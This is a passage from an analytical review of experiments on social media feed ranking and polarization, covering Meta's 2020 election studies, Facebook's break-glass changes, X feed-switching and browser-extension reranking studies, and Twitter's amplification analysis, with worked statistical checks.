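Andrew Guess of Princeton, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford, and their co-authors tested some critics' proposal to switch off algorithmic ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the algorithmic feed. The team logged what participants saw and did, and surveyed them up to five times.

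The chronological feed cut people's time on the platforms by about a fifth. The algorithmic group averaged 73% more time per day than the typical monthly user in the US, and the chronological group 37% more (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Prithvi Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the cut as 73%, which misreads the algorithmic group's figure. He also reports that participants moved some of their time to other apps, spending 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

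The mix of posts on Facebook changed as follows. The chronological figures in the first three rows are calculated from percentage changes published by the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Algorithmic | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Content from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
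| Content from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |

This is mixed evidence for the charge against engagement-based ranking. The algorithmic feed had nearly twice the share of uncivil posts, as critics would expect, but a much smaller share from untrustworthy sources. Because people with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platforms, the shares alone do not show how much of each they saw. If the number of posts they viewed fell in proportion to their time, they saw about a third more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the algorithmic feed (1.69 × 0.79 = 1.33) and less than half as much uncivil content (0.57 × 0.79 = 0.45). On Instagram the changes were smaller, and uncivil content did not decrease.

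After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or turnout. The comparison covers the whole ranker, including any measures Facebook had built in to demote dubious sources, so it does not isolate the effect of the engagement objective.

### Removing reshares and like-minded sources

Guess, Malhotra and Pan also led an experiment that removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. Political news in the feed fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news afterwards, probably because reshares include a lot of reliable reporting. Polarization did not change significantly.

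The third experiment dealt with echo chambers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) first measured how common they are. In the summer of 2020, the median US user got 50.4% of the posts they saw from friends, Pages and groups on their own political side and 14.7% from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side. The researchers then demoted all posts from like-minded sources, including family photographs, for half of 23,377 volunteers over the same three months.

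On a typical day, a control participant saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, and a treated participant saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, and a smaller number came from the other side. Treated participants also reacted to, commented on or reshared a larger fraction of the like-minded posts they still saw than control participants did, which suggests that some of the demand for such posts comes from users.

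Nyhan and colleagues preregistered eight measures of attitudes, and none changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of them. The treatment lowered the like-minded share by 0.77 SD, so if the link between exposure and attitudes is linear, a full SD of exposure over three months moves attitudes by less than about 0.16 SD (0.12 / 0.77). None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant either. For ethical reasons, the team only reduced like-minded content, and it warns that adding more might increase polarization more than removing some reduces it.

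### What the null results support

The three experiments support the fairly narrow claim that changing one American adult's Facebook feed in one of these ways in the autumn of 2020 would probably have left that person's political attitudes about the same at Christmas.

Many readers drew a broader conclusion. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) collects the headlines, including Politico's "Facebook doesn't make people more partisan". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Wagner and other critics object that nobody serious had blamed the platforms alone. Clegg also wrote that there was little evidence of meaningful effects on political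 attitudes at all, a much stronger claim that needs evidence collected over years. *Science* overreached in the other direction when it put "Wired to Split" on its package of papers, since none of the experiments had found that the algorithm divided people. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta asked the journal to add a question mark and the journal refused.

The main difficulty is that three months may be too short to detect harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a feed raises hostility by 0.01 SD each quarter. The like-minded experiment could not have reliably detected that, since its smallest detectable effect on affective polarization was 0.019 SD. If every quarter's effect lasted, the total after ten years would be 0.4 SD, a large change for a whole population. If half of the accumulated effect faded each quarter, the total would never exceed 0.02 SD (0.01 / (1 − 0.5)). The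 three-month results fit both cases. Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of persuasion are often small and temporary, which favours the second case, and they found no difference between newer and longer-standing members of Facebook.

People may also have formed their views on Facebook long before 2020 and kept them when the feed changed. A later experiment on X, described in Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, gives this reading some support.

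The survey questions may also have been too blunt. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the Election* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) points out that short changes to a product seldom shift attitudes people care about. Iyer worked at Meta for more than four years. The paper cites an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, in which big changes to the algorithm also had no measurable effect on users' well-being. That study concluded that surveys should ask people about particular bad experiences on the platform instead of relying on general questions about sentiment. This is good advice for future surveys, but it doesn't make the null results evidence of harm, because blunt questions would produce the same results if there were no effect.

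### The emergency changes of November 2020

In a letter published in *Science* in September 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed experiment. Meta made them around the election, partly to slow false claims of voter fraud. Guess and his co-authors had not reported these changes, which altered the feed of the control group they were comparing with the chronological feed.

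The public has details of only some of these changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One cut a post's distribution by a percentage equal to the system's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement, so a post scored at 60% lost 60% of its reach. Another demoted posts that matched keywords about voter fraud, and others demoted publishers with low scores for news quality. Facebook withdrew the keyword measure on 30 November and several others in early December, before the experiment ended. It brought them back after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

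To see how much the changes might matter, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta that counts views of news links. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy news outlets was around 24% lower than before and after. The experiment's own result was that untrustworthy content had a 40.9% smaller share in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. (This is the same gap as the 68.8% increase behind the table above, taken from the other side, since 1 / 1.688 is about 0.59.) If the temporary changes removed 24% of what the algorithmic feed would otherwise have shown, the correction runs as follows, with the chronological feed set at 1:

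- Algorithmic feed as it ran: 1 − 0.409 = 0.591
- Algorithmic feed without the changes: 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.778
- Remaining gap: 1 − 0.778 = 0.222, or about 22%

On these assumptions the ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but its advantage was only a little over half as large.

The 22% is an illustration and should not replace the published figure. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets that a rating service marks as mixed or worse for factual reporting. Guess's team counted any post from sources with two or more reports of misinformation, whether or not it linked to news. The periods also differ, since only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after 3 November. If the 24% reduction applied to those days alone and people viewed the same amount every day, the average reduction over the experiment was 13%, and the corrected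 gap is 32% (1 − 0.591 / 0.866).

The emergency changes also may not have caused the whole 24% drop. The drop lasted through December, when Facebook had already withdrawn several of the measures that Jackson describes, though others may have stayed in force. Some measures could also have affected both ranked and chronological feeds. For example, Facebook stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, which would leave fewer posts from such groups to appear in either feed. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election rumours might have distorted their estimate.

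Jackson reports that Guess and his co-authors stand by their process and results, and say they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta did. Their paper had warned that the results might differ under another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues consider this warning insufficient because the system changed during the study. *Science* responded to the letter with an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

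Both sides are partly right. Random assignment still protects the comparison, because the two groups lived through the same weeks and the same news. But the team estimated an average over at least two rankers, roughly 40 days of one and 51 of another. That average is correct for the autumn of 2020 but doubtful for the algorithm that Facebook runs in an ordinary month. Jackson reports that Meta gave a congressional committee a full list of the changes with their dates, but that list is not public. The most direct check would be to compare the two groups' exposure week by week, before and after 3 November.

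The changes' effect on the null result for attitudes is less clear. Without them, the two feeds would have been more alike in untrustworthy content, so there would have been less reason to expect their readers' attitudes to diverge. But the measures against hate speech may have made the algorithmic feed more civil than usual. If so, the experiment understated a difference in civility that could affect hostility. The letter concerns exposure and includes no estimate for attitudes.

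### Whether ranking separated left from right

Another dispute concerns an observational study in the project. Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and their co-authors followed political news links among 208 million US users. For each link, they compared the people who could have seen it, because a friend, Page or group of theirs had posted it, with the people whose feeds showed it. They scored ideological segregation from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, where they share none. Segregation was higher among those who saw the links than among those who could have, and the researchers took this as a sign that ranking helps to separate the two sides.

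Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, replied in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the increase appears when the authors count by website but not when they count by individual story. A hypothetical video site shows how this can happen. It hosts one video that only conservatives watch and another that only liberals watch. The two audiences are completely separate, but they look perfectly mixed when counted by site. If the ranker then shows fewer links to that site and leaves the rest of the feed unchanged, the segregation index for websites rises even though no story's audience has become more one-sided.

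According to Messing, González-Bailón responded by pointing to a breakdown in the paper's supplement. When segregation was measured by story, ranking slightly increased it for links posted by friends and Pages and decreased it for links posted in groups, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Messing has a stake in this, because he co-wrote a 2015 paper that gave individual choice more weight than the algorithm. But he is right that stories are the better unit, and González-Bailón and her colleagues write in their discussion that counting by website understates segregation. The evidence that ranking increased segregation on average is therefore weak. Neither count covers Facebook's suggestions of friends, Pages and groups, which helped determine what each person could have seen.

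### Effects that individual randomization misses

Each experiment changed the feeds of a small group, about 11,700 people in the like-minded one, while nearly all of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the US went on as before. A simple model shows what this leaves out. Let *a* be the effect on a person's hostility of having their own feed ranked, and *b* the effect of everyone else's feeds being ranked:

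hostility = baseline + *a* × (own feed ranked: 1 or 0) + *b* × (share of other users with ranked feeds)

Moving one participant to a chronological feed changes the first term from *a* to 0. The share of other users with ranked feeds stays at practically 1 for both groups, so *b* cancels out and the experiment estimates only *a*. Turning off ranking for everyone would remove *a* + *b*. With invented values of 0.01 SD for *a* and 0.10 SD for *b*, ranking would raise hostility by 0.11 SD, but the experiment would estimate an effect of about 0.01 SD. A larger sample would only make the estimate of *a* more precise.

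Iyer and Schroeder believe that most of the harm lies in *b*. Politicians and publishers who see that divisive posts spread further will write more of them, and these posts reach everyone, including people with chronological feeds and people who read about the resulting quarrels in a newspaper. A participant with a chronological feed also saw what friends had chosen to share from their own ranked feeds.

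Iyer and Schroeder do not estimate *b*, however, and it could be close to zero or even negative. If ranking shows people less from untrustworthy sources, as the chronological-feed experiment suggests, then ranking everyone's feed gives those sources less reason to publish. Messing also notes that affective polarization has fallen in Britain, Germany and Japan, where people also use social media. This is evidence against a large *b* that works the same way everywhere, but not against one that depends on American parties and television.

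A direct test would randomly assign whole communities to use the ranker or go without it for years. Iyer and Schroeder think this is impossible. Even if it could be done, it would miss any effect on national politicians, who write for all the communities at once. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) recommends combining experiments with observational evidence and learning from climate science and epidemiology, which also study systems that nobody can randomize as a whole. That is reasonable, but observational evidence brings back the rival explanations that random assignment removes.

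### Results that go out of date

Kevin Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, admires the experiments but doubts that they taught anyone very much. A field experiment's findings are useful elsewhere only if they hold at other times and places, and the usual way to check is to repeat the study, which nobody can do here. Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in 2021 under pressure from TikTok, so the 2023 paper described a product that no longer existed. Munger is scathing about the papers' caveats, such as the remark that results might differ under another ranking system, which he reads as an admission that a different experiment might have produced different results.

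Tucker, who co-led the partnership, concedes part of this in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, where he and Allen write that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings. But some findings may stay valid longer than others. The finding that the chronological feed contained 68.8% more untrustworthy content depends on one ranker and one season's posts, and the emergency measures show that such a figure can change within weeks. The finding that adults' feelings about the parties barely changed in three months, under three quite different changes to the feed, depends more on the people than on the software. It is more likely to hold for the next version of Facebook, though it might not hold on a new kind of platform or in a younger population.

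### Reading a company-assisted study

These disputes suggest several things to check in any study a company helped run, including the small print of the paper and its supplement.

- What the control group received. "The standard algorithm" is not an adequate description if the company can change it without notice. A good paper gives a dated list of ranking changes during the study, or at least shows its main results week by week.
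- The range of effects that the data exclude. "No measurable effect" in the like-minded experiment means nothing as large as 0.12 SD within three months. If a paper gives no such range, its null result may only reflect a small sample.
- Which designs and data the company refused, and why. A published list of refusals would have told readers about the network data. Without one, they have to rely on an observer like Wagner, and most studies have none.
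- Who agreed to take part. About 1.3% of the Facebook users who saw the invitation consented. Participants in the like-minded experiment used Facebook more than the average user and were better educated than most Americans. Weighting can correct for traits that the researchers measured, but not for whatever else makes a person volunteer.
- How many of the promised papers have appeared. Clegg announced 16, and Iyer's primer listed six in its update of May 2025. Findings that arrive late get less attention, even if nobody has suppressed them.
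- Whether the company's summary matches the paper. Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers were out, and held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.
- Whether an outsider can rerun the analysis. The project's data are open to researchers with a doctorate or equivalent who apply and then work inside a secure archive, as Princeton University's data service explains. That allows a check on the statistics. A check on how Meta produced the data would need the ranking code and the logs, which remain with Meta.

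## Experiments run without the company's cooperation

Researchers can also change people's feeds without asking the platform. They can pay users to switch to another setting the platform offers, or ask them to install a browser extension that reorders the feed before it reaches the screen. The company then has no control over the research questions, the data or the write-up. Three large experiments of this kind, all with American participants, found small effects on political opinions or feelings, whereas Meta's 2020 experiments had found none.

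### Paying people to switch feeds

In 2023, X users could choose between a "For you" tab, which an algorithm filled and ordered, and a chronological "Following" tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run a field experiment with 4,965 active users from YouGov's panel (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using, and paid them $2.50 for staying on it and returning for a second survey about seven weeks later.

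This produced two experiments, each comparing people the team had told to switch feeds with people it had told to keep the one they had. One experiment covered the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the other covered the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. People gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, objected more to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and took a more pro-Russian view of the war in Ukraine. Switching it off changed the index by 0.02 SD, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The off experiment was large enough to detect a reversal. A calculation from the published p-value rules out a leftward shift of more than about 0.03 SD. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization,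 so on that outcome the results agree with Meta's.

The raw figures for three of the measures show the pattern:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

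After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on resembled those who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm shifts its users fairly quickly and the shift lasts. But the feeds people started on were not randomly assigned. The chronological users were older, more often white and more often college graduates (63% versus 56%), and the two groups may have held different opinions before either used the algorithm.

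### Why switching off may show nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts that people follow. Some participants ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts differed by only one percentage point. The algorithm also showed more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organizations. People who switched it on started following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, conservative accounts produced roughly 24% of the posts in these people's chronological feeds, compared with roughly 15% for people who had never switched.

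Anyone who turns the algorithm off therefore returns to a feed that it has already altered. In a hypothetical example, conservative posts make up 15% of the feed for someone who has never used the algorithm, 26% for someone who uses it now, and 24% for someone who used it for a year and then turned it off. An experiment that turns the algorithm off would compare 24% with 26% and find almost no effect. It would miss the full effect, the difference between 15% and 26%, because none of its participants has a feed that the algorithm never altered. Meta's chronological-feed experiment had this design, so its null result is consistent with both a harmless algorithm and one that had already had its effect.

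The explanation is plausible but has three weaknesses. The most serious is that users had chosen their own initial feeds. Random assignment guards against selection bias within each of the two experiments, but not in the comparison between them. Suppose that the algorithm has no lasting effects, but that people who choose chronological feeds are easily swayed by it and people who accept the default are not. Switching it on would then move the first group and switching it off would leave the second where it was, which is what happened. The difference remained when the team reweighted the two groups to match on traits such as age and education. The team also used those traits to predict who would choose the chronological feed. The effect did not vary significantly with the predicted choice, although it did with the actual choice. The team acknowledges that traits the survey did not measure,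 such as a desire for control, may account for part of the difference. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), has the same reservation, although she considers the idea of persistence probably the paper's most important contribution.

The evidence about following is also thin. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the team collect data on which accounts they followed, and the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% amounts to about ten people. The estimate of 9 percentage points for their chronological feeds has a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5. Random assignment shows that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and what they thought, but not that the new accounts changed their minds.

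Finally, most people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since it was the default and they had to switch away from it deliberately. If the algorithm's effects last, it should already have affected them. One possible answer is that the 2023 algorithm, in use after Musk bought the company, promoted different accounts from earlier versions.

A more direct test would be to switch the algorithm on for chronological users and, some weeks later, switch it off again for a random half of them. If the algorithm's effects persist, the half returned to the chronological feed would keep their new opinions. Until someone runs this test, the X experiment is a good reason not to conclude that an algorithm had no effect just because switching it off had no detectable effect. It is much weaker evidence that Facebook's algorithm had changed its users' politics before 2020.

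### What the X experiment tests

Paying people to change a setting tests the whole ranking system's effect on attitudes, and the extension and the lists of followed accounts provide some evidence about the steps in between. The "For you" tab both reorders posts and adds posts from strangers, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. It also cannot show why the feed leaned to the right, although Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist whom Science Media Centre Spain also quotes, regards the lean as a by-product of ranking for engagement.

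Larger changes in exposure also did not produce larger changes in opinion. Among Democrats, switching feeds raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, yet their opinions hardly moved. Among Republicans and Independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet they account for nearly all of the shift in opinion. People may be open mainly to messages they already half believe, but the sample is too small to test this reliably.

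The design depends on participants keeping their promise to use the feed they were assigned. About 85% reported doing so always or most of the time. The team could check the setting directly for those who ran the extension, and 89% of them had the right one. But the check covered only the moment they ran it, and people willing to install research software are probably more compliant than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues therefore compared people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. This keeps the comparison random, but people who ignored their assignment dilute the measured effect. Participants also knew which feed they had. The team did not tell them its hypotheses, but any theories they had about what X's algorithm does to people could have affected their answers.

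### Reordering the feed in the browser

A browser extension avoids some of these problems because participants need not know what has changed, and because researchers can design a feed that no platform offers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one on X in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published the study under another title in 2025. The extension works as follows:

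1. When the participant opens the "For you" feed on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts that X has sent.
2. It passes them to the researchers' server, where a language model picks out the political ones.
3. The model checks each political post for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expresses at least four of the eight counts as hostile.
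4. The server moves the hostile posts down or adds more of them, and the extension displays the result. This takes about three seconds when the feed first loads, and the control group waits just as long.

The study lasted ten days, starting with a three-day baseline with no changes, and 1,256 people completed it. In the first experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half. In a separate second experiment, with 529, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Hostile posts had made up about a tenth of what people saw. The extension cut exposure to them by 91% in the first experiment and raised it by 23% in the second.

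People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). But the samples were independent and both results went in the predicted direction, so together they are considerably more convincing than either alone. In short surveys inside the feed, people reported about five points less anger with fewer hostile posts and about five points more with extra ones. These differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

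The two effects are about the same size, although one change in exposure was four times as large as the other. Hostility may depend on something other than how many hostile posts a person sees, such as whether they see any at all, or the estimates may be too rough to compare.

Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so few can have been tailoring their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. Chenyan Jia, who co-wrote the study, stressed to Northeastern University that the team removed nothing from anyone's feed because it was wary of objections about censorship.

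This design tests whether exposure to posts changes people's feelings. The Meta experiments altered the feed in broader ways and found no such effect, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to do harm. Their experiment did not test whether X's own ranking puts such posts in front of people. The team suspects it does, because political posts draw more engagement than others, but in the same data hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

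The team measured feelings the day after the experiment ended, so the study cannot show whether the change would have lasted or grown. The team also chose participants likely to show an effect. All identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds had to be political, which excluded about a quarter of the people screened.

### Five alternative rankers on three platforms

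The largest experiment of this kind grew out of a competition. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to propose healthier ways of ranking posts, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The organizers chose three and added two rankers of their own. They then used a browser extension to test the five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 participants, around the 2024 US presidential election. About two in seven participants were controls and kept the platforms' own ranking, while the team assigned each of the others one ranker for the whole study. All the groups, including the controls, had the same built-in delay.

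Several rankers look for "bridging" posts, those likely to appeal to people on both sides or to show qualities such as curiosity and compassion. In the table, polarization is measured in standard deviations and time in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it does | Affective polarization | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
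|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves bridging posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves insults and outrage down | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
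| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates for polarization are negative, and together they give a reduction of 0.027 SD, with a confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. The average gap in warmth between a participant's own party and the other was 40 degrees, and it narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, or less than 4%. Stray and colleagues describe this as undoing two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization.

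Even this small effect is uncertain. The 1.5-degree effect is not statistically significant by itself, but the effect on an index that combines it with a question about friendships across party lines is. About half of the reduction in that index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which narrows the gap but is not what most people mean by reconciliation. The team had also registered ten main outcomes. If there were no real effects, ten independent tests would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one result that passes the 5% threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Trust in other people rose slightly, which fits the team's interpretation.

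The two extension studies support each other, but their headline results aren't directly comparable. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. The 2.1 degrees measures only warmth towards the opposing party, while the 1.5 degrees measures the gap in warmth between the parties, which also changes when people cool towards their own.

Participants had altered feeds for between about three months and a little over four before the final survey, although the project ran for about six. The two rankers that only reorder posts started on 6 September 2024, the other three started in October, and the final survey took place in mid-January. Even the shortest treatment was much longer than ten days, and an effect that depended on novelty would probably have worn off.

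The control group had each platform's normal ranking, so the experiment tests whether a different ranker would do better, whereas the charge against engagement-based ranking is that the existing one does harm. A feed with extra news from reliable outlets could reduce hostility even if the normal feed had no effect on it, just as exercise can lower the blood pressure of someone whose diet did nothing to raise it. So the five negative estimates don't establish that the platforms' algorithms tend to polarize people by default, which Stafford infers from them in *Another algorithm is possible*, a newsletter post about the study.

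### Whether less hostility costs engagement

The paper's subtitle claims less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's newsletter made the same claim under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. If this were generally true, platforms would have little commercial reason to refuse such changes. Stafford objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. The pooled estimates are −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about −7% of the average time participants spent there), −0.20 on Reddit (about −11%) and +0.32 on X (about +11%).

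Stafford accepts that the gain on X roughly balances the losses elsewhere. The paper's combined estimate for the three platforms is −0.19 minutes a day, which does not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. But its confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to +0.03, so the data are also consistent with a loss of nearly 5% of participants' time. And because the platforms do not share their profits, a 7% fall in time on Facebook is a loss for Meta whatever happens on X.

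The pooled figures for time also seem to describe only two of the five rankers. They match, to within 0.001 minutes, the paper's separate estimates for the two Uprank Bridging rankers combined. A plain average over all five gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and only +0.13 on X. The discrepancy probably arises because the regression compares people who are the same number of days from their start date, and it counts most of the control group's days from early September, when only the two Uprank Bridging rankers went live. That would leave almost no controls for comparison with the three rankers that began in October. The polarization estimate comes from a different regression and agrees with the plain average of the five.

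The results support a narrower claim, that a platform's existing feed need not be the one that holds people longest. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization and raised time on X by 0.48 minutes a day, about 16%. But the extension altered all three sites at once, so we can't tell whether the changes on X caused the reduction in polarization. That reduction was 0.027 SD in the full sample. Among participants who had not used X at all before the rankers started, it was 0.015 SD and no longer significant, which might suggest that X mattered most, but the estimate returned to 0.027 SD when the team added people who had used X for up to five minutes a week.

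The team does not know why X differed. Stafford speculates that X had infuriated its users so much that they found the alternatives a relief. That does not explain the result for Diverse Approval, which cut time on X by half a minute a day but barely changed time on the other two sites.

Participants with altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on an index covering useful information, meaningful contact and upsetting content. Most of the difference came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests this happened because the rankers lacked user testing, or because more news about the other side is depressing.

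The earlier study on X is also inconclusive. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and expect any true effect to be small. But people who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they viewed, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A drop of more than a third would matter a great deal to a platform, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was real.

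### Phones, dropouts and money

An extension of this kind works only in a desktop browser, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. The extension didn't change their phone feeds, so the measured effect is probably smaller than a full change of ranker would produce. The team also expects a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because it would also affect other users and authors in ways that experiments on individuals don't measure. But authors might learn to write posts that score well on the classifiers without being less divisive.

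Keeping participants is difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The early losses are less of a concern because everyone had an unaltered feed for at least the first 14 days, so nobody who left in the first week could have been reacting to a ranker. The treatment and control groups answered the later surveys at nearly identical rates. In the feed-switching experiment, people who had to change their setting dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues recalculated their findings under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropouts did not explain the results.

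Small effects also make these experiments expensive. Recruitment for the five-ranker study cost over $400,000, and more than 250,000 people began the screening survey. Detecting effects half as large would require about four times as many participants, which would cost more than $1.6 million at the same price per participant. A team might not be able to find that many people, because Stray and colleagues report that for a few weeks they had nearly exhausted the American market research industry's capacity to supply new recruits.

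## Separating the engagement objective from the rest of the system

Researchers who switch users between a ranked feed and a chronological one measure the combined effect of every difference between the two. The engagement objective is only one of those differences, though critics usually attribute the result to it. A ranked feed also shows older posts and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The company may demote some material in it under its moderation rules, and the owner may promote favoured accounts. A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often. If one of these other differences caused the harm, the harm would continue even if the company stopped optimizing engagement.

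### Twitter's own control group

When Twitter introduced its personalized timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological one. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Ferenc Huszár and his co-authors, who were Twitter staff or paid consultants, compared this control group, with nearly two million daily active accounts, to a sample of users who had the personalized timeline. They measured how many people in each group encountered a given set of posts:

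amplification = (share of the personalized group reached / share of the control group reached) − 1

If a party's posts reached 10% of the control group and 25% of the personalized group, their amplification would be 150%.

The team applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. Personalization increased the reach of every major party. In six of the countries, it increased the reach of the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart's. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour).

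When the team compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, it found no association between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. In a hypothetical example, two parties have two politicians each, and the politicians in each party start with the same audience, 10% of users. Personalization then doubles every politician's reach to 20%. One party's politicians still share a single audience, so the party's reach also doubles to 20%, an amplification of 100%. The other party's politicians end up with entirely separate audiences, so its reach grows to 40%, an amplification of 300%.

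Because Twitter assigned the groups at random, something about the personalized timeline must have caused the extra reach, but the study could not identify what. Huszár and his co-authors mention that parties use Twitter differently and leave the mechanism to later research. Research Live (2021) reports that two of Twitter's staff wrote that the question was difficult because amplification is "a product of the interactions between people and the platform". Twitter invited outsiders to test explanations.

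Engagement is one possible explanation. Right-wing politicians' posts may have drawn more replies and likes per view, in which case the ranker would have predicted more for them. Checking this requires view counts for each post, which outsiders lacked for years. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, which analyses posts by members of Congress from 2007 to 2019, lists the lack of view counts as a limitation.

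Other parts of the system could have produced the same figures. Control users saw only posts and retweets from accounts they followed, so a party whose posts appealed to strangers would gain from personalization even if its followers ignored it. A politician who posts rarely, or late at night, would gain from any timeline that shows older posts. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the two groups to improve the ranker, so the personalized timeline was partly a product of the experiment. Control users also saw posts that people with personalized timelines had retweeted, which probably made the measured differences too small.

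### More anger, but also more Elon Musk

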